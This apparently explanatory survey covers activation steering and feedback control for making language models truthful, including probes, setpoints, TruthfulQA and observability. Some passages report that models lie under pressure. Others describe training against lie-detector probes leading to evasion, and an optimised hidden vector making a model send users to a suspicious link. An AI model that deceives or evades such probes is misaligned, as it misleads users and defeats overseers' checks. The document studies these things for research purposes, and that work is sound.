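# Feedback control and supervision for steering language models toward truthful outputs

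## Basic concepts of language models, truth and feedback control

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Chat assistants run on such models and sometimes make fluent but false statements. While computing an answer, a model produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, which anyone running the model on their own machine can read and change before the answer comes out. Feedback control is the branch of engineering that measures how far a system is from its desired state and uses the measurement to correct it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Researchers have begun to apply feedback control to language models. If a model sometimes represents the right answer internally but outputs a different one, a controller might be able to correct it.

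The premise has some support. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It then ranked the answers using either scores based on the model's output probabilities or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the probability scores did, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

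But a gap of this kind does not always require a controller. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model always answered YES and so scored 50%, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one; guessing gives 0.5.) However, the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO also ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, and shifting the cut-off between the two answers by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81% without changing any activations.

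Being able to read the correct answer from a model's internal activations does not guarantee that its output can be corrected. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a model flagged 65 of 144 medical hazards in short patient cases, although a probe distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The most effective edit tested on that model corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made it miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously detected.

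### Tokens, layers and steering

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the hazard test, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

Each layer contains two modules. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the work of layer $k$ as

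$$x' = x(k) + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x(k))), \qquad x(k+1) = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')),$$

where Norm rescales the vector. Both modules add to $x$ and neither replaces it, so $x$ runs through the whole network as a kind of running total. This is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. An answer of 100 tokens therefore takes about 100 passes through the stack.

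Since the layers communicate by addition, an outsider can add something too. That is all basic steering amounts to:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v,$$

with $h$ the activation, $v$ a steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. The weights stay as they were. In code, as vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* demonstrates, the edit is one extra line inside the loop over layers. The post builds an honesty vector by running Mistral-7B over about 300 simple facts, cut off at various points, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play an untruthful one. The main direction in which the two sets of activations differ becomes $v$.

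The test question was what to tell your boss when a late party has made you late for work. Without steering, the model suggested an apology that vaguely blamed "unforeseen circumstances". At a strength of 2, it suggested admitting the truth and apologising. At −1.5 it suggested a plausible lie, that the party had been a work event, and at −2 it suggested telling the boss that the sky was green. The useful range is therefore narrow, the equation does not specify it, and a strength that suits one sentence may well be too large for another.

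### The parts of a control loop

A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures 17, 3 below its target, and turns on the heating. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops and the heating runs longer, though the thermostat needs no information about the window. Feedback is attractive mainly because it corrects for influences that nobody foresaw. Each part of the loop has a counterpart in a language model.

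| Part | Heated room | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System | the room | the network, with its weights fixed |
| State | temperature of air and walls | the activations that determine what the model does next |
| Sensor | thermometer | a probe, or any other reading taken from activations |
| Actuator | radiator | an edit to the activations |
| Setpoint | 20 degrees | a target value for the reading |
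| Error | setpoint minus reading | setpoint minus reading |
| Disturbance | an open window | a misleading prompt, an unlucky choice of token, an inaccuracy in the controller's picture of the layers |

The missing piece is the rule that turns an error into a correction, and its multiplier is the gain. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, give a version that one can follow by hand. Take a direction $v$ of length 1 and let the reading be $\beta = v^\top z$, which measures how far the activation $z$ extends along $v$. With a setpoint $\beta^*$ the error is $\beta^* - \beta$, and adding $(\beta^* - \beta)\,v$ is the smallest edit that puts the reading exactly on target. (Their actual controller also multiplies the correction by a gain matrix at each layer.)

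Suppose the setpoint is 5 and two activations read 3 and 6. The feedback rule adds 2 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, so both end at 5. A fixed vector of strength 2 takes them to 5 and 8, pushing the second activation further past the target. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the damage that steering does to fluency to this kind of unnecessary push. Many tokens already fit the desired behaviour, and steering them anyway moves the residual stream away from the states that occurred in training.

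Control engineers call a fixed correction open loop. A heater on a timer is open loop, and so is a prompt that asks for honesty, since its wording does not change in response to the answer. A closed-loop system takes measurements as it runs and adjusts its correction in response. The literature applies these labels loosely. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) class prompting as open loop and activation steering as state feedback, but the steering formula they give adds the same vector regardless of the activation. Nguyen and colleagues describe standard steering as a proportional controller, whose correction is proportional to the error. But the "error" in their account is an average difference between desired and undesired examples, computed before the model receives any question. Skifstad and colleagues seem right to object that such a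 controller is effectively open loop.

Directional ablation is an exception among the simple methods because it is a closed loop, though a crude one. It computes $x - r\,r^\top x$, where $r$ has length 1, which removes the component of the current activation $x$ along $r$. The size of the edit depends on the size of that component, and the setpoint is zero.

A steering loop differs from a thermostat in its sensor. A thermometer measures the temperature that the thermostat regulates, but no instrument can measure truth from a model's activations. The controller instead receives a number that tended to be higher on truthful examples. The loop can therefore hold this number on target while the model's answer is false, just as a thermostat mounted directly above a radiator will keep its own reading at 20 degrees while the room stays cold.

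### Two time axes

A feedback loop needs successive moments at which to measure and correct. A language model offers two series of them.

One runs through the layers, within the computation of a single token. Layer number plays the part of time, and the controlled system is

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the computation of layer $k$ and $u_k$ is the edit. Skifstad and colleagues work on this axis, as do Nguyen and colleagues. The loop has only as many steps as the model has layers, every layer obeys different equations, and the whole episode is over before a single new token appears.

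The other axis runs from token to token along the answer. Eshraghi and colleagues take a reading $\hat{s}_t$ at one chosen layer for each token $t$, standardised so that 0 is its typical value, and define the error as $e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t$ for a setpoint $s^*$. The push has a fixed size, and the controller sets the probability that the current token receives it. That probability rises when the readings have stayed below the setpoint for a while.

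The choice of axis matters because the model cannot take back a token once it has generated it. Each token joins the text from which the model computes the next, so the state grows with the answer, as Nosrati and colleagues point out. Once an answer to a question about heart attacks has opened with "Yes, coughing can", later corrections have to work against that opening. A controller on the layer axis acts before the model generates the token. But if it restarts at every token, it keeps no record of earlier errors and may miss a slow drift over a paragraph. A designer can run both loops at once.

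### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

A feedback loop could regulate a language model's truthfulness, honesty or accuracy, which are easy to confuse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) instead defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Accuracy depends only on belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as accurate when its belief matches the facts.

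Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. As a working definition, Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

One fact can serve for all three. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%.

- **Accuracy:** a model that gives 11.4% whenever someone asks neutrally is accurate on this point.
- **Honesty:** a model that gives 9% under neutral questioning, and also writes 9% in a press release, is honest and wrong.
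- **Truthfulness:** a model that writes 11.4% in the press release is truthful, and so is one that declines to give a figure.

A model could be truthful but dishonest if it believed a figure was 9% but wrote 11.4%, the correct figure, to please a client. Honesty guarantees truthfulness only if the model's beliefs are correct.

False answers have different causes, and we should not expect steering to correct all of them. For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, but the correct product is 152,643. If the model never computed the correct product, steering its activations in any direction will not produce it, and at best a controller can get the model to say "I don't know".

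Repeating a myth is a different kind of error. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. They call answers like the second imitative falsehoods. People write them often, so training a model to imitate text makes them likely. A model that repeats a myth may well also represent the truth internally. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found a 40% difference between how accurately a probe on LLaMA-7B told true answers from false ones and how accurately the model answered. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, since recognising a true answer is easier than producing one and random guessing would already classify half the cases correctly. Still, steering looks most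 promising for this kind of error.

The remaining cause is lying. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that give a model a reason to contradict the answer it gives to a neutral prompt, for instance while drafting a press statement for an employer. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. A method closely related to steering, which trains small add-on weights to pull activations toward an honest direction, raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Neither method came close to eliminating lies. Even a method that did would only make the model state what it believes, which may be false.

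*Representation Engineering* (2023) sorts untruthful answers into failures of capability, where the model lacks the truth, and failures of honesty, where it has the truth but does not report it. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart from the answer alone, since a repeated myth could be either.

### TruthfulQA and MMLU

Most experiments on truthful steering report results on TruthfulQA, the source of the mirror example. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, each written to invite a common misconception. Of these, 437 were kept after filtering out questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by always answering "No comment". Graders therefore also mark whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. In 2021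 the best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, and only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

Results are usually summarized by the truthful-times-informative score, which multiplies the percentage of answers that are true by the percentage that are informative. A model that always declines to answer scores zero because none of its answers are informative. For the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B, Skifstad and colleagues report 57.02% true and 96.96% informative, which gives a score of 55.29%.

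The product of the percentages of true and informative answers can differ widely from the percentage of answers that are both. For GPT-3, 58% of answers were true and 63% were informative (21% true and informative, plus 42% false and informative). The product is about 37%, far above the actual 21%, because so many of the true answers were uninformative. The difference nearly disappears when almost every answer is informative. For Qwen2.5-32B, the percentage of answers that are both true and informative must lie between 54% and 57%. The benchmark has other weaknesses, which affect how much can be concluded from its scores.

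A controller may also make a model more truthful but less capable in general. Researchers commonly check for this with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam over 57 school, university and professional subjects. Skifstad and colleagues give the model five solved examples before each question. They did not use MMLU to tune their controller, so that it could reveal damage the tuning had missed. On Qwen-2.5-14B, their controller raised the truthful-times-informative score from 53.17% to 76.28% but lowered the MMLU score from 78.80% to 71.66%. MMLU would still miss some damage, since a steered model that picks the right letter may be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

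## Defining and labelling the truthful state

A controller that steers a model toward truth needs a numerical target, which comes from examples sorted into two groups. Any feature that differs between the groups on average becomes part of the target, whether or not it relates to truth, so the choice of examples largely determines what the controller regulates. Researchers have sorted examples in five main ways.

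| Source of labels | The two groups | What could separate them instead of truth |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Canada" | how likely the text is |
| Answers checked against a reference | answers that a grader accepts and answers that it rejects | how familiar the question is, or the grader's errors |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | the same sentence after an order to be honest and after an order to deceive | a persona |
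| Sycophancy data | answers that agree with the user and answers that disagree | agreement in general, or hedging |
| No truth labels | a statement and its negation | any other property that differs between the two |

### What the labels capture

Short factual statements are the cleanest material, but in ordinary text true statements are often also likely ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A direction in the model's activations computed from these statements alone could therefore represent likely text instead of truth. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives France the highest probability of any country. A direction that correctly separates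 true from false statements of both kinds therefore cannot be measuring likelihood alone.

A direction can pass this test at one layer and fail it at another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe to the plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, it classified those statements almost perfectly but labelled almost all their negations wrongly. This inversion disappeared in the middle layers. A controller that used the early directions could therefore push the model the wrong way whenever a sentence contained "not". The directions also depend on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without the question. A target measured on bare statements may therefore not suit a model that is answering a user.

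A dataset's labels can also be predictable from its wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on short word sequences, without access to a language model, and compared it with Marks and Tegmark's probes. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, and the probes scored 0.97. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than wording. But when both were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, close to the wording classifier's 0.00. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

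Plausibility is another confound. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separate valid from invalid arguments in much the same way as they separate plausible from implausible claims. A steering target meant to favour valid reasoning may therefore also favour conclusions that are merely plausible.

A controller has to work on a model's own answers, which are longer and messier than test statements. Checking those answers against a reference gives labels for truthfulness, the property TruthfulQA measures. But models answer familiar questions correctly more often, so a direction learned from these labels may separate familiar questions from obscure ones unless the data contain right and wrong answers to the same question. The labels also do not distinguish sincere mistakes from lies, and they include any errors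 the grader makes.

Paired instructions provide labels without anyone having to check whether a statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard pair of system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The same text follows both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the…". The probe learns which prompt came first, so the labels record an intention to be honest or deceptive. The researchers drop the last five tokens of each response so that the probe cannot learn whether the sentence turns out true.

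Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On one part of MASK, the benchmark for lying under pressure, the standard instruction pair produced an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Earlier probes of this type also flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

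Varying the instruction and the answer separately can show which one a direction follows. In one test set from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI salesperson gives the same prewritten answer about a T-shirt under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. In another, the scenario stays fixed and the answers differ. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) put the two in conflict. Their prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction, and they labelled such statements as lies. A probe trained on those labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so a controller that raised the probe's reading would tend to favour falsehoods.

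Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, looks like a promising proxy for untruthfulness. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a 2023 post, averaged activation differences over 5,000 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to questions of opinion. Subtracting the resulting vector from Llama-2-7B's activations improved its answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions don't include a user's opinion.

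The sample answers suggest that the model corrected some errors but may also have hedged more. Asked about a penny dropped from the Empire State Building, it switched from "you would be killed" to "you would be fine", a real correction. Asked where fortune cookies originated, it switched from "China" to "a bit of a mystery", which is right but could also result from a general tendency to hedge. Readers suggested in the comments that a random vector might work as well, or that the vector might only make the model attend less to the earlier part of the prompt. The author thought the second explanation unlikely because the vector also aligned with words such as "truth" and "agree".

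A sharper test is to have the user assert both sides of a question. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, subtracted the average activation for agreement from the average for disagreement and added the result to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On matters of taste, such as cats against dogs, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 20%. Among items that started with similar rates of agreement, the drop was 89% for sycophantic ones and 14% for factual ones, so the vector did not produce blanket disagreement. Testing only false claims would have missed the drop in agreement with true ones, because the model already rejected the false claims. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied clearly different subspaces, yet the steering direction overlapped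 equally with both.

Better labels might help here. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim even though it would otherwise give a different answer, from genuine agreement with a correct claim. Comparing these two groups holds agreement constant, which Buchan's contrast does not.

The last option is to do without truth labels. Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods that Marks and Tegmark discuss, uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values. It looks for a probe $p$ that gives the two members opposite verdicts with confidence, so that

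$$p(x) + p(\text{not } x) \approx 1.$$

The equation does not uniquely identify truth, because any property that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation also satisfies it. And if $p$ satisfies the equation, so does $1 - p$, so determining which end of the direction is the true one requires information from outside the model. Marks and Tegmark note that probes of this kind have trouble generalising.

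*AntiPaSTO* (2026) replaces labelled answers with pairs of prompts, one describing the model as honest and the other as dishonest. It then trains an edit so that a positive and a negative setting move the activations in opposite directions, with penalties for incoherent text. On Gemma-3-1B the method scored 21.4 ± 5.5 on a measure that credits intended changes of answer and penalises others. The method is self-supervised in that nobody grades answers during training, but the word "honest" still acts as a label. It is therefore open to the same objection as the paired instructions, that it may find a persona rather than truthfulness.

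Pooling the sources works for detection but does not seem to help with steering. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on several kinds of truth together with sycophantic and inverted lies, and it performed well on all of them. To test steering, they measured how much an edit to Llama-8B widened the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of data widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and they nearly vanished where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, which is where a controller would be most useful. For steering, it seems better to collect labels on the particular kind of falsehood one wants to correct.

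### A direction, a region or a basin

Even with good labels, "truthful state" can mean more than one thing. The simplest definition uses a direction $v$: an activation counts as more truthful the further it extends along $v$, and the designer chooses a target value. Another definition uses a region. A classifier $f$ scores each activation $z$, those with $f(z) \geq b$ count as truthful, and the controller acts only on the rest. Skifstad and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type, which projects activations into safe sets learned in advance.

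The third meaning is a basin, a set of states that a system moves into and stays in by its own dynamics, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Unlike the other two definitions, this one specifies what happens after the controller stops pushing. If truthful answers had a basin, the controller would need to push the model into it only once. The controller would also have to act before the model entered a basin of false answers, if one existed.

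Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, argue for the latter. They feed a model 1,000 prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello", and average the activations at each layer $\ell$ to get a centre $c_\ell$. A hallucination basin is then the ball

$$B_\ell(r) = \{\, h : \lVert h - c_\ell \rVert \leq r \,\}$$

with two further properties: activations that enter it remain inside at later layers, and activations inside it lead to the same output whatever the prompt was. The idea is that a model with too little to go on falls back to a default state and produces fluent text that has lost its connection to the question.

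Their trapping theorem supposes that each layer $f_\ell$ in some block brings activations in the ball closer to the centre:

$$\lVert f_\ell(h) - c_{\ell+1} \rVert \leq \alpha \, \lVert h - c_\ell \rVert, \qquad \alpha < 1.$$

Then, by induction, an activation that enters the ball is at most $\alpha^n r$ from the centre after $n$ layers. With $\alpha = 0.9$, ten layers reduce the maximum distance to about 35% of $r$. This bound applies to a real model only if its layers contract in this way, which has to be tested empirically.

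Cherukuri and Varshney sort answers into factual and hallucinated ones, using either a dataset's annotations or GPT-4 as a judge, and compute the average activation of each group. They then score new answers by their relative distance to the two averages. They report results for two benchmarks, along with their verdict on whether a basin exists. One of these, HaluEval QA, consists of factual questions with one right answer.

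| Model | HaluEval QA: AUC | Basin? | TruthfulQA: AUC | Basin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | yes | 0.741 | yes |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | yes | 0.738 | yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | yes | 0.607 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | yes | 0.771 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | no | 0.939 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | no | 0.944 | yes |

The theory predicts clear basins for questions with a single right answer and overlapping basins for common misconceptions. The four small models loosely fit this prediction, and the two larger ones show the reverse. The larger models had only 1,000 examples per benchmark, and the 95% interval for Mistral on HaluEval QA runs from 0.578 to 0.823. The paper's discussion puts TruthfulQA scores near 0.5 for all models, but its results contradict this.

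A more basic difficulty is that two groups of activations can lie far apart in a system that has no basins, so a high AUC is evidence for a direction that separates them and little more. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama-3.2-1B reached an AUC of 1.000 at layer 1. Given what Poulis and colleagues found in early layers, a surface difference between the texts is at least as likely to explain this result as a basin.

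Two other tests are more relevant. One tracks how often activations leave the ball after entering it, which bears on trapping, but it covers only one model and one dataset. The other, which used only five prompts, moves the activations of factual answers step by step toward the average for hallucinated answers. Cherukuri and Varshney report that the probability of hallucination rises, but that probability comes from a classifier applied to the activations, so moving an activation toward one group's average would raise it even if every answer stayed true.

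Their own steering method adds the factual average minus the hallucinated average, with a strength that depends on how close the activation is to the basin. The basin therefore affects the strength of the steering but not its direction, which is an ordinary difference of means.

### From labelled examples to a setpoint

Let $\bar z_+$ be the average activation on truthful examples at some layer and $\bar z_-$ the average on untruthful ones. Their difference has a length and a direction:

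$$e = \bar z_+ - \bar z_-, \qquad \mu = \lVert e \rVert, \qquad v = e / \mu.$$

The reading for a new activation $z$ is $v^\top z$, and Skifstad and colleagues set the target at

$$\beta^* = \lambda \mu,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that the designer tunes. Activations are larger at some layers than at others, and so is $\mu$. One fixed target for all layers would be too weak at some and too strong at others, so A-LQR, their controller, lets the target scale with $\mu$.

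Suppose that $\mu = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the target is 5, and that the current activation $z$ gives $v^\top z = 2$. The error is 3. Adding $3v$ removes it, because $v$ has length 1 and so $v^\top(z + 3v) = 2 + 3 = 5$. This is the shortest edit that works. Any edit $x$ that removes the error must satisfy $v^\top x = 3$, and $v^\top x$ cannot exceed the length of $x$, so $x$ must have length at least 3. Its length is exactly 3 only when it points along $v$.

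The formula measures the target from zero. Since $v^\top \bar z_+ - v^\top \bar z_- = \mu$, setting $\lambda = 1$ aims at the typical truthful reading only if the typical untruthful reading is 0. If the average reading is 9 for truthful activations and 4 for untruthful ones, $\mu$ is 5, and a target of 5 lies just above the untruthful average. The controller would then pull a typical truthful activation down by 4. Aiming at the truthful average would require $\lambda = 1.8$. Tuning $\lambda$ on a benchmark may well find such a value, but a designer could also aim at $v^\top \bar z_+$ directly.

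The difference between the groups' averages can match the direction of truth more closely than a trained classifier does, even if the classifier separates the groups better. Marks and Tegmark give an example in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated property, and therefore away from truth, because the tilt improves classification. The difference of means points along truth, provided that the unrelated property is balanced between the groups. In their experiments, difference-of-means directions classified about as well as the alternatives and had more influence on the model's output.

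*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the difference-of-means direction had the weakest steering effect of the directions compared, 0.155, against 0.439 for a direction from a multiclass probe. Difference-of-means is a sensible default, but a designer should test it against a trained direction on the model in question.

### Using the same labels to train the model

Labels that define a setpoint can also supply a reward for training. Steering edits activations during each run and can be switched off, whereas training changes the weights. The optimiser may raise the reward in any way, including ways that leave the answers false.

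Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data by extracting the checkable claims from Gemma's answers and looking each one up on the web. One probe located claims, and a second estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model received a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning was their score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

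The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, using the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Training alone accounted for 10 points of this. Another 13 came from the corrections resolving false claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. So a good part of the benefit came from a feedback loop that acts through text, in which the model revises its answer when a probe's reading crosses a threshold.

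The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become more cautious, although inserted corrections lowered the figure to 59.1. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps at about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade everything. However, the monitor caught only 56% of hallucinations, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of the ones caught. Gemini also graded the final results, so the same factual error by Gemini could have affected both the labels and the score.

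Training against a probe could teach a model to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by computing the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations, so it has to write text that the frozen copy represents as a good correction. After training, the probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, but the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change this.

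Evasion is a real danger because even a good detector partly relies on things other than truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a detector that depended strongly on whether a response was true but could still be fooled by a handwritten response. Evasion also depends on the training method. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), toxicity remained detectable after training on preferences between pairs of answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning with a probe penalty led to partial evasion. Toxicity is easy to see in the output, so this is only indirect evidence about truth.

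A probe can also go out of date even when the model isn't trained against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe that separated problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then trained the model further with rewards for verifiably correct answers. In ten of the runs, the old probe still ranked the problems well, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But the average score for problems without an answer had moved to between +2 and +13, where any score above zero meant "derivable". The scores for derivable problems averaged +22 to +27. After such a shift, a controller that holds the probe's score at a fixed setpoint would aim for the wrong value, so the setpoint needs to be measured again whenever the model's weights change.

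## What a controller can observe

A setpoint for truth is useful only if the controller can measure, while the model runs, how far the current activation lies from it. In most designs a linear probe does the measuring. The designer runs the model on labelled examples, records the activation $h$ at one layer and one token of each, and fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the reading

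$$\ell = w^\top h + b$$

tends to be positive for true examples and negative for false ones. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, also converts the reading into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. Take a toy activation of two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, with weights $(1, -0.5)$ and an offset of $-0.5$. The reading is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, so the probe gives a 73% chance that the example is true. A real activation has thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same and takes almost no time.

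Researchers usually grade probes by AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks examples. Suppose three true answers get readings of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and two false answers get 0.5 and −1.0. The true answer has the higher reading in five of the six possible true-false pairs (all but 0.2 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did with negations.

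Adding 10 to all five readings leaves the AUC at 0.83, because no pair changes order, and a monitor that flags the lowest-scoring answers would work as before. A controller with a setpoint of 1 would fail, because every reading would be far above the target and the controller would push them all down. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* warns that thresholds do not carry over between types of probe, or from familiar data to new data, and setpoints have the same weakness.

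A controller needs a sensor that does more than rank answers well by how likely they are to be true. The sensor must also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be true are true. It must work on topics its training data did not cover, and its readings must stay valid after the controller starts editing the activations the sensor reads.

Finally, the controller has to get the reading early enough to act on it. A probe at layer 14 can guide edits from layer 15 onwards for the same token. A sensor that combines all layers gives its reading only after the forward pass, so it can influence the next token at the earliest. A sensor that reads the last token of a finished answer is too late to steer that answer, though the model could still revise it.

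### Observability

Before choosing a sensor, control engineers ask whether the measurements determine the system's state. A system that evolves as $x(t+1) = f(x(t))$ and produces outputs $y(t) = g(x(t))$ is observable if any two different starting states produce different output sequences. For a car moving at constant speed, the state consists of its position and speed. Two position readings taken one second apart determine both, but no number of speedometer readings determines the position.

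Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, applied this definition to language models, taking the generated text as the measurement. (The "feelings" of the title are unobservable states, a definition adapted partly in jest from the American Psychological Association.) They treat the last $c$ tokens as the state, where $c$ is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in. Each step adds a token and drops the oldest. An observer who has read the output knows the last $t$ entries of the state after $t$ steps, and all of it after $c$ steps. Someone who also knows the prompt knows the state from the start. With fixed weights, the text also determines the activations.

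This argument fails for a hidden system prompt, an instruction from the operator that the user cannot see, because the prompt stays in the state permanently and need never appear in the output. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different hidden prompts of one token each and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text made up 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user prompt optimised to expose the differences reduced the largest group on GPT-2 to 1% of 1,000 candidates, but the several prompts in that group still produced identical text. One-token prompts are an extreme case, and a system prompt of several paragraphs probably leaves more traces in the output.

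In one example, an optimised vector replaces the system prompt. Asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B began with the same sentence it gave under a harmless prompt, then directed the user to a suspicious link. A controller that read only the text would have measured no error until the link appeared. The published version of the paper, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), notes that the analysis offers no method for preventing such behaviour but can show the limits of methods meant to prevent it.

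Steering is a hidden input of this kind. A user who sees only a steered model's text can no longer work out its activations. The controller still can, because it has a record of its own edits.

A controller that reads activations directly measures the model's state itself, so observability in the control-theory sense is not a problem, but the state does not include whether an answer is true. Suppose someone asks a model who the prime minister is on the day before a change of government and again on the day after. The weights and prompt are the same, so the activations and the answer are too, but the answer is true on the first day and false on the second. No function of the activations can distinguish the two cases, however it was trained. At best, a probe can detect signs that usually accompany true answers, such as the model representing a statement as true or recalling the subject well.

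### Readings before and after the answer

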